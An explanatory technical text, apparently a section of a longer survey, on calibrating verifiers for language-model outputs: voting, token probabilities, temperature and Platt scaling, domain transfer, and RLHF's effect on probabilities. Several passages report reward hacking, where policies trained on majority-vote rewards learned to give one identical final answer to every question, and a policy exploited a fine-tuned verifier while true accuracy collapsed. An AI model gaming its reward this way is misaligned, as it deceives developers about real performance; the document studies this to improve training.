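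Treating a rejection as a confidence of 0 is underconfident, because some rejected answers are right. Huang and colleagues included a baseline that guesses at random on the answers the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. Apart from noise, the precision of random guessing equals the share of right answers, so about 7% to 24% of these answers were right, depending on the mathematics dataset. For a larger collection of 226,000 rejected answers, Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of 38.5% from *TinyV* (2025). *TinyV* identifies ordinary words in the answer or the answer key as the main cause of these mistaken rejections.

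The value of a pass also depends on how often the policy answers correctly. On Skywork-OR1, the published figures imply that about 64% of the answers were right and that the Hugging Face checker accepted about 2% of the wrong ones. If only 5% of answers were right and the checker's error rates stayed the same, an answer that passed would have about a 71% chance of being right, rather than 99%. This estimate is rough because it rests on very few wrong acceptances.

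A language model can recognise more equivalent answers, but it may also accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives counts for 500 answers to competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model-based checker rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. At least 168 answers were therefore wrong and at most 332 were right, so the model accepted at most 251 right answers. A pass from it was worth at most 60%. (Gupta and Joshi quote the 168 as a false-positive rate of 33.6%, but that is a share of all 500 answers. The share of wrong answers accepted must be higher.)

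Not every learned verifier errs this way. One reward model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

In training, wrongly rejecting a good answer withholds reward and mostly slows learning, but wrongly accepting a bad answer rewards it, and the policy may learn to produce more like it. Huang and colleagues saw this happen when they fine-tuned a small verifier to recognise right answers. The verifier became more accurate on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards rose well above GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers. The policy's true accuracy then collapsed. Rewards from a different verifier, which gives verdicts without written reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

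### Ten votes from one model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual argument for majority voting. If each answer is independently right with a probability above 0.5, the majority is almost certain to be right once there are enough votes. Samples from one model aren't independent, because they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions ten times each. On 60 questions it gives the right answer 90% of the time. On the other 40 it has learned a misconception and gives the wrong answer 90% of the time. The majority answer gets about 90% of the votes on average in both groups, but it is right on only about 60 of the 100 questions.

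A single sample is right 58% of the time. If ten independent voters with that accuracy split nine to one, the odds that the majority is right would be (0.58 / 0.42)⁸, about 13 to 1, or a 93% probability. The model's samples are separate draws, but on any one question they all come from the same distribution. Drawing more samples shows more precisely which answer the model favours, but doesn't add evidence that the answer is right.

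Now suppose further training makes the model give its favoured answer 99% of the time. The average vote share rises to 0.99, but the majority is still right on 60 questions, so the confidence is now 0.39 too high, up from 0.30.

Vote share can also be too low. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time on every question has a vote share near 0.6, though the majority answer over many samples is almost always right. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that in panels of several agents, vote share often understated accuracy on general knowledge and school arithmetic, and often overstated it on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

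On hard questions, vote counts can greatly overstate how likely an answer is to be right. When GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions with at least 80% agreement among its samples, 48% of the answers were wrong, according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than the weaker models' did, but their agreement was the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Even unanimous agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined 17 errors by two models, a very small number, and found that three further samples all supported the wrong answer in six of them.

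Several studies find that training or reasoning narrows a model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers per question from two small models and found that answers became less varied after RLVR, even on questions the original model almost never solved. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept the weights fixed and only turned reasoning on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Weighting the votes by confidence did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations tested.

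Voting also helps less when a model's answers vary less. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), voting over 16 samples improved a base model's result on grade-school arithmetic by 24% and a reasoning model's by 0.4%. The reasoning model's higher starting accuracy explains part of that difference. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse.

Adding votes from different models helps less than it would if the votes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) instead splits one RLVR budget among several adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Their combined vote beat that of a single adapter trained with the whole budget.

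### Average token probability

The probability a model assigns to its own answer is another confidence signal that takes little compute to obtain, and experiments with calibration rewards use it as a baseline. Averaging it over tokens can hide a low probability on the one token that determines whether the answer is right. If a ten-token sentence names the wrong city, and the model assigned 0.5 to the city's token and 1 to every other token, the average is 0.95.

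Even without averaging, a token's probability measures how likely the model was to write it, and training can raise that probability without making the answer more accurate. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning steadily concentrated the model's probability on fewer first tokens. Althoubi reports a more serious failure in one model, where higher answer probability predicted correct answers with reasoning off but wrong answers with reasoning on. A recalibration fitted in one mode would then rank answers in the wrong order in the other.

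### Majority vote as a reward

Some developers use the vote as a training reward because it needs no answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the resulting model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the correct answers.

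On the third, harder set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the vote reward jumped. The policy had learned to end almost every response with the same answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a science dataset. The model's reasoning reached the right result, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It received the full reward because the final answer in every other sample was also 0.

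Training on votes can work at first because many rewards are right even when the majority is wrong. Suppose none of ten samples has the right answer and the most common wrong answer appears three times. The vote wrongly rewards those three samples but correctly withholds reward from the other seven, so 70% of the rewards are right. If the wrong answer appears nine times, only 10% are right. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right. In a run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the vote reward kept rising.

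Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give another reason for the early success of training on votes. Each update combines many prompts, so errors specific to one prompt tend to cancel. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random left the average direction of the update unchanged, while flipping the same share according to answer length changed it drastically. Errors in the votes behaved like random flips. Even so, the gap between the average vote reward and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 over 20 steps of training on votes, while it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 when training used correct labels. Majority accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels.

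An average can also hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tracks each problem separately and reports that, across three models, vote training lost 21.6% of problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Sometimes accuracy does rise with agreement. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models trained on the outcome of debates between copies of themselves became unanimous on 43.4% of questions, up from 13.4%, and their accuracy rose too. Developers can only tell whether this is happening by testing on labelled questions. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of their training problems, with correct answers, was enough to stop training near peak performance.

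### Replacing pass and fail with probabilities

The simplest repair is to label random samples of passing and failing answers and use the share of correct answers in each group as the confidence. In the example with 30% correct programs, a passing program gets 0.80 and a failing one gets 0.02. This fixes calibration for that policy and those tasks, but AUROC stays at 0.925. The same method works for votes, with one measured success rate for each vote share, though a wrong answer with unanimous votes still gets the same confidence as a correct one.

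To reuse the labels on other tasks, the developer can estimate t from labelled right answers and f from labelled wrong ones. The share of right answers then follows from the share q of all answers that pass:

q = tπ + f(1 − π), so π = (q − f) / (t − f)

If 14.25% of programs pass the test suite from the first example, π is 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%, and a program that passes has a 33% chance of being correct. This estimate needs no new labels, provided that t and f haven't changed. But when few answers are right, a small change in f can change the estimate a lot. If f is 0.12 instead, the same pass rate implies that only 2.7% of programs are correct, and a program that passes has an 18% chance of being correct.

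Estimating f, the share of wrong programs that pass, also takes a fair number of wrong programs. If 10 of 100 wrong programs pass, a 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If 30% of all programs are correct and 95% of those pass (t = 0.95), the probability that a passing program is correct could be anywhere from 70% to 88%.

The developer has to repeat the measurement during training as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier with no answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. Even if that verifier accepted every right answer, a pass would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 3 for the weak models and only 1.2 for the stronger ones.

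## What can temperature scaling fix, and what can it not?

Calibrating a pass-or-fail check takes only two measured success rates, one for passes and one for failures. Calibrating a verifier with a continuous score takes a function that turns every score into a success rate. Temperature scaling is the simplest such function in common use. It has one adjustable number and works well when a verifier's scores are too extreme in a consistent way. It can't correct scores on the wrong side of 0.5, and a temperature that suits one task may be wrong for another.

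### Dividing the logit by one number

If a verifier's score s is the probability that an answer is correct, temperature scaling computes

new score = σ(logit(s) / T), where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

A temperature T above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves scores away from it. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25.

The developer fits T on labelled answers that were not used to train the verifier, choosing the value that gives the rescaled scores the lowest average log loss. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this loss is a convex function of 1/T, so an ordinary optimiser can find the minimum easily.

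However, fitting the temperature on a small labelled sample can easily make an overconfident verifier more overconfident. If every labelled answer is on the correct side of 0.5, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fit pushes all scores toward 0 or 1. A verifier with 90% accuracy has about a 19% chance of making no mistakes on 16 labelled answers. To prevent this problem, Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, or adding a slight penalty to the loss.

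A language model's sampling temperature uses the same formula for a different purpose. Users set it by hand to make text more or less varied. Dividing the next-token logits by it before sampling changes what the model writes. A calibration temperature is fitted to labelled data and changes only the confidence score for a verdict the model has already given.

Calibration temperature and sampling temperature also behave differently. Raising a calibration temperature always makes a single verdict less certain. But in Mattei and Loureiro's toy model of two-token texts, lowering the sampling temperature can make the whole text less predictable. The first token becomes more predictable, but the token chosen more often is the one after which the second token is nearly a coin toss.

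### The results from 2017

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same single number to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. Guo and colleagues made the method popular in 2017 by testing it on 19 combinations of dataset and neural network, and it lowered ECE in 18 of them. The table gives five examples, with ECE in percent.

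| Dataset and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 | – |
| 20 News articles, DAN 3 | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 9.10 |
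| Reuters articles, DAN 3 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a full linear transformation of the logits. For the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, that transformation has 10,100 parameters. Guo and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 images, and the overfitting made calibration worse than no correction. They also tried a separate multiplier for each category. The multipliers came out nearly equal, so one number could describe these networks' calibration errors.

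These were image and document classifiers, not language models. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the data used to fit T came from the same distribution as the test data, which is often untrue for a language-model verifier.

### A case it repairs and a case it can't

Temperature scaling suits the 100 verdicts used earlier to illustrate ECE. The second set of accuracies in the table below comes from the same verifier on harder problems.

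| Raw score | Share of verdicts | Score with T = 2.5 | Accuracy, original problems | Accuracy, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 30% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On the original problems, T = 2.5 lowers ECE from 0.17 to about 0.01. Log loss is lowest at a slightly higher T, about 2.7, where ECE is 0.003. (A real test would use new verdicts, and the result would be less tidy.)

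On the harder problems, the raw ECE is 0.495, and T = 2.5 only reduces it to 0.34. A higher T reduces it further, but all three raw scores are above 0.5, so their logits are positive and dividing them by any positive T keeps the scores above 0.5. Since accuracy is 0.355, ECE always stays above 0.145. Log loss also keeps falling as T rises, so the fit ends at the largest T the software allows, with every score close to 0.5.

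Platt scaling solves this by adding an intercept:

new score = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

With a = 0.24 and b = −1.11, the three scores become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.26, and ECE on the harder problems is about 0.001. The slope a corresponds to 1/T, and the intercept b changes which raw score maps to 0.5. Here, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.5. When b = 0, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling.

Moving that point also changes decisions. A system that accepts every answer scoring at least 0.5 would accept all of these answers before Platt scaling and none afterwards. Rejecting them is right in this case, since most are wrong, but a badly fitted intercept can also reject good answers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes which class scores highest. It therefore cannot introduce new classification errors or correct existing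 ones.

Judges that choose between two answers can run into this limit. If the confidence is the probability of the chosen verdict, it is always at least 0.5. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20.3% of JudgeBench pairs, so no temperature could bring its ECE below about 0.30. The limit is probably also one reason temperature scaling typically failed for process reward models on AIME problems, where most solutions fail and well-calibrated scores would be far below 0.5.

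### Ranking, and inputs that need different temperatures

Temperature scaling preserves the order of scores when there are two outcomes, so AUROC doesn't change, but it can reorder them when there are three or more. Suppose a judge grades answers on a four-point scale, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the grade it chose. Its probabilities for the four grades are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 for one answer, and 0.52, 0.478, 0.001 and 0.001 for another. With T = 2, the first confidence falls from 0.55 to 0.39 and the second from 0.52 to 0.49, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly raise or lower the AUROC of this kind of confidence.

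A single temperature also can't correct both underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones, the hard-easy pattern that language models often show. The earlier verifier that scored everything 0.8 was right 95% of the time on an easy set and 65% on a hard set of the same size. A T of 0.47 would correct the easy scores by raising 0.8 to 0.95, and a T of 2.24 would correct the hard ones by lowering it to 0.65. Fitting one T on all the questions gives exactly 1, because 0.8 is already right on average.

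Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved a related result for classifiers with many classes. They assumed that pairs of classes overlap, so some inputs could belong to either of two classes. They also assumed that the network is confidently right on every training example and that its outputs change little near each one. Where two classes overlap, such a network is confident in the label of the nearest training example. The right prediction there may be 1/2 for each of the two classes, but raising the temperature can only flatten the prediction toward 1/k for each of the k classes.

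Their measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. They proved that its average is at least proportional to

(1 − α − 1/k) × log k

where α runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. Spreading the probability evenly over k classes also gives an error that grows like log k. With many classes and substantial overlap, the network is therefore no better than a uniform guess, up to a constant factor. This is true even if someone who knows the true probabilities chooses T.

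The theorem matters less for a verifier with two outcomes. Flattening a score to 0.5 is correct for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. But temperature scaling also flattens the scores of clear cases with the same raw score, which makes those scores too uncertain.

Chidambaram and Ge also ran a two-class experiment with synthetic data. After temperature scaling, ECE was 0.04 when the classes overlapped little and 0.47 when they overlapped almost completely. The 0.47 is poor evidence of a limit to temperature scaling, because the average log loss was 4.30. A large enough temperature would have given every input a probability near 0.5 and a log loss near 0.69, so the fit can't have found the best temperature. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of examples with correspondingly blended labels, did better on the same data. At the greatest overlap, ECE was 0.19 with blends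 of two examples and 0.10 with blends of five.

### Scores of exactly 0 or 1, and verdicts without a number

The logit of a score of 1 is infinite, so dividing it by the temperature T leaves the score at 1. Software usually avoids this by replacing 1 with a number just below it, but the choice of number then affects every other score.

In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions for which it stated 100% confidence. If the developer replaces 1 with 0.999999, a temperature of 10.4 lowers the confidence in these answers to 0.79, but it also lowers a stated 0.9 to 0.55. If the developer replaces 1 with 0.99 instead, the required temperature is 3.5, which lowers 0.9 to 0.65. Measuring the success rate of the answers at 1 separately is simpler. But most of the model's answers were at 1, and no function of the score can separate the right ones among them from the wrong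 ones.

Temperature scaling also needs a score, and some model providers return only text. The score doesn't have to be a logit, because dividing log-probabilities by T gives the same result, as Mattei and Loureiro show. With two outcomes, a single probability is enough to calculate the logit. A developer can therefore apply the method to a stated confidence or a vote share, although unanimous votes bring back the problem of scores at 1. If the judge outputs only "correct" or "incorrect", the developer can only measure how often each verdict is right.

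### Corrections with more freedom

Platt scaling should take the logit as its input, not the raw probability s. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that σ(a × s + b) can't leave scores unchanged for any choice of a and b, so it would distort the scores of a verifier that was already calibrated. With the logit, a = 1 and b = 0 leave the scores as they are.

Beta calibration uses three numbers:

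new score = σ(a × log s − b × log(1 − s) + c)

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that Platt scaling is the special case of beta calibration in which a equals b, and temperature scaling the case in which c is also 0. Separate values for a and b allow different corrections for high and low scores. For example, a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 0.416 turn 0.99 into 0.90 but leave 0.01 almost unchanged, at 0.015. A temperature that turned 0.99 into 0.90 would also turn 0.01 into 0.10. Beta calibration therefore suits a verifier that reliably recognises bad answers but scores good-looking ones too high. It still covers only a limited family of curves. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recommends considering methods without a fixed formula when a verifier needs a more complicated correction.

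Isotonic regression, one of these, sorts the labelled answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring group was right more often. The earlier verifier was always right at 0.92 but right 90% of the time at 0.98, so isotonic regression gives every answer 0.95. This raises AUROC from 0.24 to 0.5, because AUROC penalizes a tie less than a reversed order.

This flexibility requires more data. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) notes that isotonic regression tends to overfit small datasets. For instance, if the ten highest-scoring labelled answers all happen to be correct, isotonic regression gives a confidence of 1 to every later answer with a score in that range.

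*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) recommends Venn–Abers prediction, which builds on isotonic regression. For each new answer, it fits the isotonic curve once as if the answer were right and once as if it were wrong, which gives two probabilities. A wide gap between them suggests that there are too few labels near that score. The method uses only the order of the scores, so dividing all the logits by a temperature beforehand does not change the result.

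### Temperatures that depend on the input

If different inputs need different temperatures, a second model can predict the temperature from the input. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for every token. Its method adds one transformer layer that takes the language model's internal state as input and outputs a single multiplier for all the logits of the next token. The multiplier doesn't change which token is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

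The layer was trained on a general collection of instructions and answers, with a loss that depends on whether the language model's top choice for a token was right. The layer learns to raise that token's probability if the choice was right, and to spread the probability evenly over the vocabulary if it was wrong. Ordinary log loss worked less well, possibly because it can make the model more confident on tokens it gets wrong.

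The table compares ECE for chat models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on two sets of open questions.

| Model and benchmark | No correction | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

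Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature on the same instruction data, not on the benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show how well a temperature fitted on labelled MMLU questions would have done. They explain that the single temperature did poorly partly because most tokens in ordinary text don't determine whether an answer is right. They also chose how to weight the two parts of the loss partly from results on MMLU and TriviaQA, so the adaptive figures may be slightly optimistic. In the Llama-2-13b row, the adaptive method has a lower ECE but a worse Brier score than the single temperature (0.200 against 0.185).

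*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts one temperature for a whole task without using any labels from it. A small network, trained on many labelled tasks, estimates the best temperature from the language model's internal state. For a new task, the network estimates a temperature for each unlabelled question, and the task's temperature is the average of these estimates.

Thermometer was tested on each of the 57 MMLU subjects after training on the other 56, using Llama-2-Chat 7B. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.260 without correction, 0.119 with one temperature fitted on the other subjects, and 0.078 with Thermometer. A temperature fitted on the subject's own labels lowered it slightly further, to 0.062, but this method beat Thermometer only when there were at least about 30 labels.

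Shen and colleagues also tested Thermometer on the model's ratings of its own free-form answers. On six datasets it wasn't trained on, Thermometer lowered average ECE from 0.127 to 0.065, while a single temperature fitted on the training datasets gave 0.071. Fitting a separate temperature on each dataset's own labels gave 0.029, so labels helped much more here than in the MMLU test.

The table summarises what each method can do for a verifier with two outcomes.

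| Method | Can move a score across 0.5 | Effect on ranking | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | None | A small labelled sample |
| Platt scaling | Yes | None if a is positive | A small labelled sample that reflects the task's success rate |
| Beta calibration | Yes | None if a and b are positive | A somewhat larger labelled sample |
| Isotonic regression | Yes | Creates ties | A large labelled sample |
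| Adaptive temperature | No | Can change it | A general training set and access to internal states |
| Thermometer | No | None within a task | Many labelled tasks, unlabelled questions from the new one, and access to internal states |

### Moving a correction to a new task

Developers often want to fit a correction on a task with labels and use it on a task without them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code, summarization and general knowledge. Two small language models wrote the answers. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and stated a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the answer was. The study covers 1,176 transfers, each of which applies one judge's correction from one domain to another.

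Each domain had 40 items. Afrin and Shihab fitted the corrections on 24 items from the first domain and tested them on 24 from the second. They used the second domain's other 16 items as labeled examples to fit corrections directly on the new task.

The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the corrected scores have a worse Brier score on the new domain than the raw scores. The table covers the main 448 transfers, from eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each method's Brier score is the average raw Brier score plus that method's average change.

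| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Brier score | Harm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature | One other domain | 0.267 | 0.13 (0.02–0.26) |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 0.17 (0.03–0.37) |
| Platt | One other domain | 0.362 | 0.34 (0.18–0.48) |
| Isotonic | One other domain | 0.336 | 0.33 (0.18–0.46) |
| Temperature | 16 items from the new domain | 0.243 | 0.09 (0.00–0.24) |
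| Platt | 16 items from the new domain | 0.278 | 0.12 (0.00–0.31) |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between a harm rate of 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain and 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted elsewhere. That comparison changes both the method and the source of the labels. When only the source changes, using labels from the new domain reduces the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling but only from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling, and the intervals for temperature scaling overlap almost completely.

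Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its intercept depends on the success rate in the domain it was fitted on. In 20.3% of the fits, the slope was below 0.01, so the correction gave almost every answer the same score. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can only move scores toward or away from 0.5.

The Brier scores also show that these judges' confidence was of little use. A verifier that always reports 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 on any data. The judges' Brier scores were much worse than that before correction and barely better after the best correction. Most of the improvement from temperature scaling therefore came from moving badly overconfident scores toward 0.5.

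Platt scaling fitted on one domain and applied to another helps better judges less. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299 (lower is better), and Platt scaling fitted on another domain made it worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised that score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by 0.052 and did not make it worse in any transfer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one judge, so the result may not apply to other frontier models.

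The study has other limits. Tests on 24 items are noisy, so only the averages over many transfers mean much. In summarization and TruthfulQA, the labels came from word overlap with a reference, except in borderline cases, which a small language model decided. These cases made up 65% of the summarization labels. Some judges often failed to give a readable number. Those cases received a score of 0.5, but leaving them out hardly changed the results.

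### Why unlabelled data can't guarantee a repair

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task using only labelled data from the old task and unlabelled data from the new one. Suppose every item in the new task looks the same and gets the same score. The share of right answers could be 25% or 75%, and the available data would be identical in either case. The method would therefore give the same confidence in both cases, and that confidence would be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

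Thermometer's results don't contradict this, because the proof rules out only a guarantee that holds without further assumptions. Thermometer relies on new tasks resembling its training tasks, which was a reasonable assumption when it was trained on 56 MMLU subjects and tested on the remaining one.

Another common assumption is that an answer with given content is equally likely to be right in both tasks, and only the mix of answers changes. If the first task also covers everything found in the new task, the developer can give more weight to labelled items of the kinds common in the new task. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights recover the new task's loss. But in their experiments, a simple classifier could nearly always tell the two domains' questions apart by their words. Because the domains barely overlapped, the weights came out nearly equal, and weighted Platt scaling did no better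 than ordinary Platt scaling.

A difference in accuracy between two tasks is a weak sign that a verifier calibrated on one will be miscalibrated on the other. Suppose a verifier scores half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, and is calibrated on the first task. On a second task, the answers scored 0.25 might be right 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error on the second is 0.5. Across the main 448 transfers, the accuracy gap correlated at 0.25 with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling, and the interval included zero. With answers from the second language model, the correlation was 0.09.

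Measuring the accuracy gap also requires labels from the new task. Afrin and Shihab based a formal test on this gap, which rejects a correction only when its calibration error must exceed a set limit. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, the test detected about 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded the limit.

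## How does preference training change a model's output probabilities?

Preference training, which teaches a language model to favour the answers people like, can make all of a verifier's scores too extreme in the same way, an error that a single temperature corrects. It can also cause errors that no temperature reverses. This matters for any verifier that takes its confidence from a chat model's probabilities, such as P(True) or the probability of a judge's verdict token.

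### Why the probabilities move apart

Developers train chat models in stages. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts and answers, and preference training follows. In RLHF, the policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model. Training raises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

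average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π and π_ref are the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each answer to a prompt, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β is the strength of the penalty. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

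β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy can't change the first term, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*. For two answers A and B, this means that

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (r_A − r_B) / β

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, the reward for A is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.39, which raises them from 2.33 to 17.2. The probabilities become about 0.95 and 0.05. If the reference model was calibrated, A is right on 70% of such questions both before and after training, but the model's confidence in A has risen from 0.7 to about 0.95.

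Training with an accurate reward model can still make output probabilities far more extreme than the annotators' preferences. If three of four annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the correct Bradley–Terry reward gap is log 3. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 3¹⁰. If the two answers started out equally likely, A becomes 59,049 times as likely as B, although a quarter of the annotators preferred B.

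DPO aims for the same optimal policy as RLHF with a reward model. If each pair of responses in its data has only one preference label, its loss keeps falling as the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A reward model's margins keep growing for the same reason.

### When one temperature can undo it

Suppose the reward is c times the logarithm of the reference probability. Then exp(r / β) is the reference probability raised to the power c / β, and the best policy is

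π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β)

Training has raised every probability to the same power, so dividing the log-probabilities by T = 1 + c/β restores the reference model's probabilities on every question.

This case can arise naturally. If the reference model writes A and B in the proportions in which people prefer them, and the reward model predicts those preferences correctly, the reward gap equals the difference between the log-probabilities of A and B. Then c is 1, and T is 3 when β is 0.5.

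The table compares this case with a reward that is always 1 higher for answer A, perhaps because annotators like its style. In both cases β is 0.5.

| Reference probability of A | After training, c = 1 | T that restores it | After training, fixed bonus for A | T that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 3 | 0.985 | 1.9 |
| 0.70 | 0.927 | 3 | 0.945 | 3.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.646 | 3 | 0.900 | 11.0 |

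With the fixed bonus, a temperature of 3 would give 0.80, 0.72 and 0.68, which is too low for the easiest question and too high for the hardest. Xie and colleagues designed their adaptive temperature partly because RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts on different inputs.

The result is worse if the bonus goes to B. When the reference model gives A a probability of 0.7, training lowers it to 0.24. The model then picks B with a confidence of 0.76, though B is right only 30% of the time, and temperature scaling cannot lower that confidence below 0.5.

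The formula describes the best possible policy for the prompts used in training. Real training doesn't fully reach that policy, and it mostly rewards conversational text rather than the letters A to D on an exam. Only experiments can show how the effect carries over to exam questions.

### The early evidence

Kadavath and colleagues studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In what they call a quick experiment, they also tested a policy trained with RLHF. Its calibration was very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. The formula predicts that one temperature will work on all three if reward follows the reference model's log-probabilities, with c/β = 1.5. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature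 couldn't fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with plots of the model's calibration before and after post-training, meaning all training after pre-training. The model was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after post-training. This comparison of a single model can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of other post-training steps, but researchers still cite it, for example in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

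If training distorts a model's answer probabilities, the model's stated confidence might be more reliable. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this with five RLHF models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Several of the models didn't provide token probabilities, so the baseline was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, although the result is often described as a comparison with token probabilities. The table shows ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the highest probability counted as its confidence.

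| Model | Agreement of ten samples | One stated number | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
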